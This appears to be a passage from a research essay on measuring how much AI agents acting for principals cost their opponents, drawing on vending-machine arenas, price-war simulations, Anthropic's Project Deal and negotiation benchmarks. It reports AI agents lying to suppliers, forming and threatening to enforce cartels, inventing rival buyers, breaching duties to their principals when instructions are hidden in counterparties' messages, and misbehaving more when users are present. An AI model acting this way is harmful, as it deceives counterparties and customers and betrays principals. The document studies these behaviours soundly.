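Suppliers are neither rivals nor customers, so even the combined measure would leave out their losses from these lies. If the supplier that matched the false quote would otherwise have charged $1.35, it lost 35 cents on every can. Customers may have gained if some of the saving reached them through lower prices. To detect the harm to suppliers, an overseer would have to count their losses too, or compare the agent with one that negotiated honestly.

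Models could do well without misconduct. GPT-5.5 beat both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came last in the games where it started every cartel. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never caught lying, has the highest average in the solo test, at $15,515, but solo results can't show how a model would treat competitors. GPT-6 Sol, however, won three of the four games in September despite lying to suppliers.

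One plausible reason the colluders did badly is that customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option. A firm that stays out of a cartel can charge slightly less than its members and take most of their sales.

The September results also allow a rough estimate of what the presence of competitors cost each model:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
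|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | $3,898 (27%) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | $2,607 (25%) |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | $1,141 (12%) |

These differences resemble losses against the inaction baseline, except that the competitors are absent instead of idle. They come from six solo runs per model and four shared games, so luck could explain much of the smaller ones. It is also unclear from them which of its two competitors cost a model the money, or how much of that money customers saved.

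### Whether anyone enforces the high price

A cartel gives each member a reason to cheat. In the example with two firms, if the rival keeps to its 30 units, the agent earns most by making 45 units. The price falls to 45, the principal earns 2,025 instead of 1,800, and customers' surplus rises from 1,800 to about 2,813. The rival's profit falls from 1,800 to 1,350. A measure that counts only the rival would record a loss of 450 because the agent broke an illegal agreement.

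Cheating gains the principal 225 each period if the rival doesn't react. If the rival returns to ordinary competition, the principal earns 200 less per period than in the cartel, so two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Economists therefore define a cartel by how its members would respond to cheating. A high price alone isn't enough to identify one, since firms may also charge too much out of habit.

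Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested the response directly. They copied a simulated market mid-run, including every agent's history and all the random draws to come. In the copy, they forced one of two firms to cut its price by 10% for one period, then compared the other firm's later prices in the copy and the original. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that then also charges 1.63 has a response of 1 per unit of the cut. Even without a cartel, a firm that maximises only its current profit lowers its own price by about 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut.

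One experiment trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The agent trained only against copies of itself learned to charge a fixed markup and settled near the competitive price. In the first training run of each kind, two other pairs charged about twice their cost.

| Rival during training | Profit compared with competition | Response to a forced 10% cut | Effect on the firm that cuts |
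|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last price | 1.50 times | 0.00 | Gains 0.39 |
| Cheats by undercutting | 1.49 times | 1.00 | Loses 0.18 |

The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit. Agents in the first pair had learned that a price cut provokes a response, so they kept prices high, but they would not have punished a cut themselves. Agents in the second pair had learned to match a cheater's price, which is enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable when two such agents compete. Someone who saw only prices and profits could not tell the pairs apart.

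The enforcement was weak and inconsistent. Only four of nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that enforced their high prices. Even in those, re-runs showed that the cheater gained money from price cuts of up to 5%, although the other firm matched them, and lost money from cuts of 20%.

Most language models that Tran and Yu tested without further training did not punish cuts either. Of the nine they tested on pricing, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did, with a response of 1.01 compared with 0.37 for a firm maximising current profit. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

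Customers lose the same amount at a given price whether or not anyone enforces it, but enforcement affects which baseline that price should be compared with. If the agents agreed to keep prices up and punish cheating, the baseline is the lower price customers would have paid without the agreement. If each agent charges too much because it misjudges the market, there may be no agreement to remove, and the remedy is a better pricing agent.

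The study also gives a reason for caution about threats like those Opus 4.8 made. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and the open-weight pricing agents did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. To learn whether the vending cartels were enforced, a researcher would have to copy a running game and force one member to cut its price. Tran and Yu's results come from much simpler markets with two firms, and mostly from small models, so they don't establish how stronger agents that exchange emails for a year would behave.

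### Price wars

Competition can also go too far. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which five firms, all run by the same language model, sold one product for 365 days. Each firm started with 500 in cash, and its costs were 1 per unit plus overheads of 2 a day. A firm that ran out of money left the market permanently. Of the 50 potential customers, those who arrived on a given day compared a few randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. The researchers ran each setting three times.

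When customers compared three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Most of them failed, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times cost. Firms run by GPT 5.4 followed a similar pattern. Firms run by Sonnet 4.6 settled on steady prices without special instructions.

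Customers gain from a price war while it lasts and lose afterwards, so a measure that includes them has to cover both periods. Suppose a customer buys one unit a day, at 0.90 for the first 30 days and 3.42 for the other 335, instead of 1.94 throughout (the prices and dates for the war are invented). The customer saves about 31 in the first month and pays about 496 extra over the rest of the year. A penalty calculated after one month would reward the agent for helping customers.

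Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by telling some firms to keep their prices above unit cost whatever their competitors did. This worked when each customer saw only one firm's price. With three of the five firms following this instruction, bankruptcies fell to between 13% and 20%, depending on the model. When customers compared all five firms, at least 65% of firms still went bankrupt, even if every firm had the instruction. Easier comparison normally helps customers, but here it made firms undercut each other more aggressively, which helped leave customers with a monopoly.

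A firm that refuses to sell at a loss is not fixing prices, because it needs no agreement with anyone. But the instruction somewhat resembles Fable 5's "market stabilization", and prices in the stable markets ranged from 1.45 to 2.69 times cost. Customers paid less than a surviving monopolist would have charged, but perhaps more than if the firms had competed hard without going bankrupt, so whether they were better off depends on the alternative.

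Karten and colleagues also propose a single score for an agent's effect on a market, the average of four parts called stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model that scored higher than every other model they tested. However, the welfare formula uses the share of the market that survives, not what customers pay. Stability depends on bankruptcies and on how much prices fluctuate. Five firms that fixed a high price and never changed it would get full marks for both welfare and stability.

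## Estimating the baseline in experiments with AI agents

In the lawsuit and market examples, a formula gave the opponent's result under every baseline. Nobody has such a formula for a real agent, but an experimenter can run the same contest many times and change only who represents the principal. The opponent's measured loss is then

(opponent's average result against the usual representative) − (opponent's average result against the agent)

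This estimates the loss against the otherwise-achieved baseline. The inaction baseline often needs no experiment, since in a negotiation it is simply no deal.

The opponent, the stake and the instructions have to stay the same. The experimenter should also assign the representatives at random, because principals with strong cases might otherwise pick the better agents.

The experimenter has to run the contest many times because luck affects who wins. Suppose the usual lawyer wins 50 of 100 simulated trials and the agent wins 75 of another 100. The difference has a standard error of √(0.25/100 + 0.1875/100), or about 6.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the agent's advantage runs from about 12 to 38 points. To measure an advantage of only 5 points with a standard error of 2.5, the experimenter would need about 800 trials with the lawyer and another 800 with the agent.

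### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had a budget of $100. A Claude agent then advertised, haggled and closed deals for each person on the company's Slack, without consulting them again.

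The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants handed over the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real and how the four differed only after answering a survey.

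Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| What changed with Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
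| Price of the same item, with Opus selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Each price effect is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A narrower comparison used 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, and found a difference of $3.64.

These estimates are close to measured losses. If the seller would ordinarily use Haiku, a buyer who faces Opus instead loses about $2.68 per item. Assuming the effects of each side's switch add up, they nearly cancel when both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, and the price rises by 23 cents.

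Anthropic also reports average prices for all the goods sold, which were $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the same-item estimate for a change of buyer, but these averages don't compare identical goods. The items ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, and if Haiku buyers happened to buy more of the expensive ones, their average would be higher even if they haggled just as well. The baseline should therefore come from the same-item estimates.

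The researchers assigned the models at random, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the deals that went through were not a random set. Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers as well as at haggling with them. The seller gains the extra $2.68 either way, but if a different, keener buyer paid it, no single buyer lost that much because of Opus.

Price comparisons also leave out people who got no deal. If an owner would accept $10 for a lamp and a weaker agent fails to sell it for $30, the owner misses a gain of $20, but this loss doesn't appear in the price data.

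### One bicycle and two baselines

One of the items was a folding bicycle in need of repair. When Haiku represented the seller, it went for $38. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 when both had Opus. Suppose, with invented valuations, that the bicycle was worth $20 to the seller and $90 to the buyer. The seller's result at $38 then looks quite different under two baselines:

| Baseline | Seller's gain under the baseline | Seller's gain at $38 | Measured loss |
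|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 18 | −18 |
| Both sides have Opus | 45 | 18 | 27 |

Even with the weaker agent, the seller did better than with no sale, but got $27 less than with equal representation. The $27 is the difference between the two prices, so it doesn't depend on the invented valuations. However, the same two agents might have settled on a different price if they had haggled again, so one pair of deals can't show how much of the $27 was due to the model.

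This comparison also changes who represents the seller, whereas the otherwise-achieved baseline changes who represents the buyer. If the buyer is the principal and the seller the opponent, the buyer can reply that they had no part in the seller's choice of agent. An overseer who worries about people with weak agents would still want to know about the $27.

People may not notice such a loss. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Even so, an overseer has reason not to rely on complaints to find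 out who is losing.

Instructions mattered less than the model. Participants who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more, but mostly because they had also named higher asking prices, and the rest of the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up experiment, in which agents traded books for employees in six offices. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model made the bigger difference. For the otherwise-achieved baseline, a description of the principal's ordinary means therefore has to name the model, because "an AI agent told to bargain hard" is too vague.

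All four markets in the December experiment used Claude on both sides, so we can't use them to compare either model with people haggling for themselves, which is still the ordinary way for most people to sell a used bicycle.

A better agent may also hurt some opponents much more than others. *Project Deal* gives averages, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which compares cheaper models with more capable ones in simulated supply-chain bargaining, separates patient from impatient parties. When buying from an impatient seller, the most capable models exploited the seller's impatience more fully than the basic models did. In the other combinations, capability made little or no difference to how the parties divided the gains. An average over all opponents would therefore understate the loss a stronger agent causes impatient sellers.

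### Misconduct that leaves the result unchanged

An experimenter can also keep the agent the same and change something about the principal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether an agent negotiates differently when its user is there to consult. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games. In half of them, both agents had only written descriptions of what their users wanted. In the other half, one agent could question a user simulated by another language model, and needed that user's consent to the final deal.

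Having a user present raised the payout for the user's side by 13.7% on average. In five of the seven games, the two payouts add up to a fixed total once the parties agree, so a better deal for one side is worse for the other. In one such game, a seller with a cost of 40 bargains with a buyer who values the item at 90. Suppose having a user on the seller's side raises the price from 65 to 70 (invented prices). The buyer is then 5 worse off than in the same negotiation without the user, but still 20 better off than with no deal.

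Pan and colleagues also used a language model to check for misconduct towards the other side, namely false statements about the negotiation, unsupported urgency (such as threatening to turn to buyers who don't exist) and promises about terms that were not up for negotiation. The share of agents that did at least one of these rose from 2.6% to 5.5%.

Two further versions of the experiment limited what the user did. In one, a passive user answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you".

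| User's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Agents that misbehaved towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| No user | – | 2.6% |
| Present but passive | −0.3% | 3.7% |
| Gives advice only at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% |

When the user was passive, payouts barely changed but misconduct rose by about 40%. An agent's misconduct was also almost uncorrelated with its own payout.

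A measure based on results will miss misconduct that doesn't change the result, whichever baseline it uses. Suppose two agents both buy an item for 65, but one of them invented a rival seller. V(actual) and V(baseline) are the same for both agents, so the measured loss is too. Even the fair-play baseline gives a loss of zero if the price would have been 65 without the lie. To detect the lie, an overseer has to read the messages.

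Some false statements may have raised the speaker's payout while others lowered it, which could also produce the near-zero correlation. Testing this would require rerunning the same negotiations without the statements. Many of the statements may also have been honest mistakes, since the category includes any inaccurate account of the offers so far. The model's judgments of the transcripts matched a human reader's fairly well, but the researchers checked only 20 negotiations.

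The rates also depend on what counts as misconduct. Agents with a user presented a flexible preference as a fixed condition in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents without a user. One user described a figure as a strong target, not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues exclude this behavior from the misconduct rate because it can be a legitimate bargaining tactic. Someone who considers it a lie would conclude that misconduct is much more common than 5.5%. Anyone who uses the fair-play baseline also has to decide whether this tactic is fair.

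Results can be just as misleading about an agent's skill. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that knew what the other side valued took account of it, but often made the concessions that got them less in return. This information shifted the agreements slightly but didn't reliably help the agents that had it. An opponent's measured loss may therefore be small because the agent tried to press its advantage and did it badly. A better model with the same aims could cause a larger loss.

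### Exact replays against a scripted opponent

Language models can give different replies each time they run, so two runs of a negotiation may differ even if the experimenter changes nothing. A scripted opponent removes some of this variation. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) gives the opponent a fixed rule for choosing its offers, so that differences in results come from the agent under test.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It contains 252 everyday situations, such as a disputed refund or a medical bill, each tested with seven tactics by the other side. Fixed rules determine the other side's offers based on what the agent does and reveals. If the agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, the other side offers exactly those terms and won't change them.

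When the agent also follows fixed rules, nothing is left to chance. Liu ran a careful rule-based agent twice through the same scenarios, the second time with one added sentence that stated its limit. The score was the surplus

(v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the value of the agreement to the principal, r is the principal's limit and v* is the best value that a faithful agent could have reached. Adding the sentence cut the average surplus from 0.70 to 0.00. In money, suppose a customer will accept a credit of $145 or more and could get at most $195. A surplus of 0.70 means a credit of $180, and a surplus of zero means $145, so the sentence costs the customer $35. Because everything else was identical, the sentence must have caused the whole difference.

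This works only for rule-based agents. With a language model, the experimenter can add the same sentence, but the model's later replies also vary by chance, so the result is an estimate. Liu tested two small models this way. In pairs of runs that both ended in agreement, and where the model had not already revealed its limit, the added sentence lowered the surplus by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other.

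This result is exact only in the simulation. The surplus fell to zero because the other side is scripted to exploit a known limit completely, and Liu notes that today's language models often fail to do so. Against a real company's agent, the sentence might cost less than $35.

The same design can isolate the effect of what the other side writes, because four of the tactics change the wording of its messages but not its schedule of concessions. The share of runs in which the agent breached a duty rose by 16 percentage points when the other side hid an instruction to the agent in a message, but by only 1 point when it gave a false deadline.

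The duties are those an agent owes its own principal, such as keeping secrets and staying within its authority. Seventeen models that anyone can download achieved the right outcome without a serious breach in 6% to 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for the careful rule-based agent. Of the agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach. Liu didn't measure the opponent's loss, but an experimenter could adapt the benchmark to do so by keeping the other side's rules fixed, running each scenario with the principal's usual agent and with a new one, and comparing what the other side paid.

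### From simulations to real disputes

Nobody can replay a real lawsuit, because after one trial the witnesses have testified, both sides know each other's arguments and the judge has decided. The closest substitute is to offer help to some litigants at random, as in the experiment with tenants in Los Angeles. This gives the average loss over many opponents but can't show what any one of them lost.

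Such a trial also measures the effect of offering help, and some people will not accept the offer. Suppose half of the tenants who are offered an AI agent use it, and tenants who get the offer win 10 percentage points more often than tenants who don't. If the offer made no difference to tenants who ignored it, the agent raised its users' chances of winning by about 20 points. A landlord who faces one of these users therefore loses about twice as much as the difference between the two groups implies.

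Researchers could instead simulate the lawsuit, but the simulated opponent may not react as a real one would. In the earlier lawsuit model, an opponent facing the AI agent does best to cut its own effort. A script that fixes the opponent's effort would miss this reaction, so the script should fix a rule for how the opponent responds. Real opponents also get angry, run out of money or hold out for an apology, and rules for such behavior are hard to write.

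The choice of participants also affects the estimate. Anthropic's participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. Companies bargaining over large contracts would probably give their agents quite different instructions.

Results also date quickly. Opus 4.5 was the company's leading model during the December 2025 experiment, and by September 2026 Andon Labs was testing Opus 5.5 in its vending-machine simulations. Few sellers now need to know what it costs to use Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. We also can't assume that a new model will behave like an old one. In the study by Pan and colleagues, a user's presence raised the payout by 19.0% for Haiku 4.5 but by only 1.7% for the newer and more capable Claude Sonnet 5, which was not statistically significant. The methods will outlast these figures, but someone has to repeat the measurements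 whenever the agent or the principal's ordinary means changes.

### Training with a penalty on the opponent's loss

No experiment appears to have trained or tested a language-model agent with a penalty for an opponent's measured loss in a lawsuit, an auction or a negotiation. The closest is probably the earlier grid-world experiment in which two agents need the same key.

Some recent work on training agents uses other penalties and rewards:

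- *Loyal Agents* (2026) penalises a negotiating agent for leaking its principal's private information, which protects the principal and not the opponent.
- *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) adds a reward for good moral reasoning, as scored by another model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The score depends on the agent's reasoning and on whether its action fits that reasoning, with no baseline for the other player's result.
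- *Faynt* (2026) trains agents to play the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee and rewards them for hurting the opponent: 1 for each life taken and 0.01 for each percentage point of damage. In the earlier notation, this is a negative λ. The agents also get a penalty for departing from how they played before this stage of training, so there is a baseline for their conduct but none that limits the opponent's loss.

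*RLVP* (2026) may be a better model for contests, although its tasks have no opponent. It rewards an agent for the outcome and separately penalises forbidden steps. In a test on computer tasks, this cut harmful actions to about a sixth and did not significantly change how often the agent succeeded, although the small model rarely solved the tasks in either case. Such a penalty could cover a lie that left the price unchanged, if the designer could list the forbidden steps and detect them reliably.

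A direct test of penalties on the opponent's loss would be fairly simple to run against a scripted opponent. By the algebra, agents trained with a signed penalty should behave the same way whether the baseline is inaction or the usual representative, and agents penalised only for losses should not. The experimenter would need an accurate estimate of the baseline for the losses-only penalty. Suppose an agent is exactly as good as the usual lawyer in a suit over 100, and the experimenter estimates the lawyer's average result from 25 simulated trials, with a standard error of 10. A signed penalty would still average zero because errors in the two directions cancel, but a losses-only penalty would penalise the agent for an average loss of about 4 that it did not cause.
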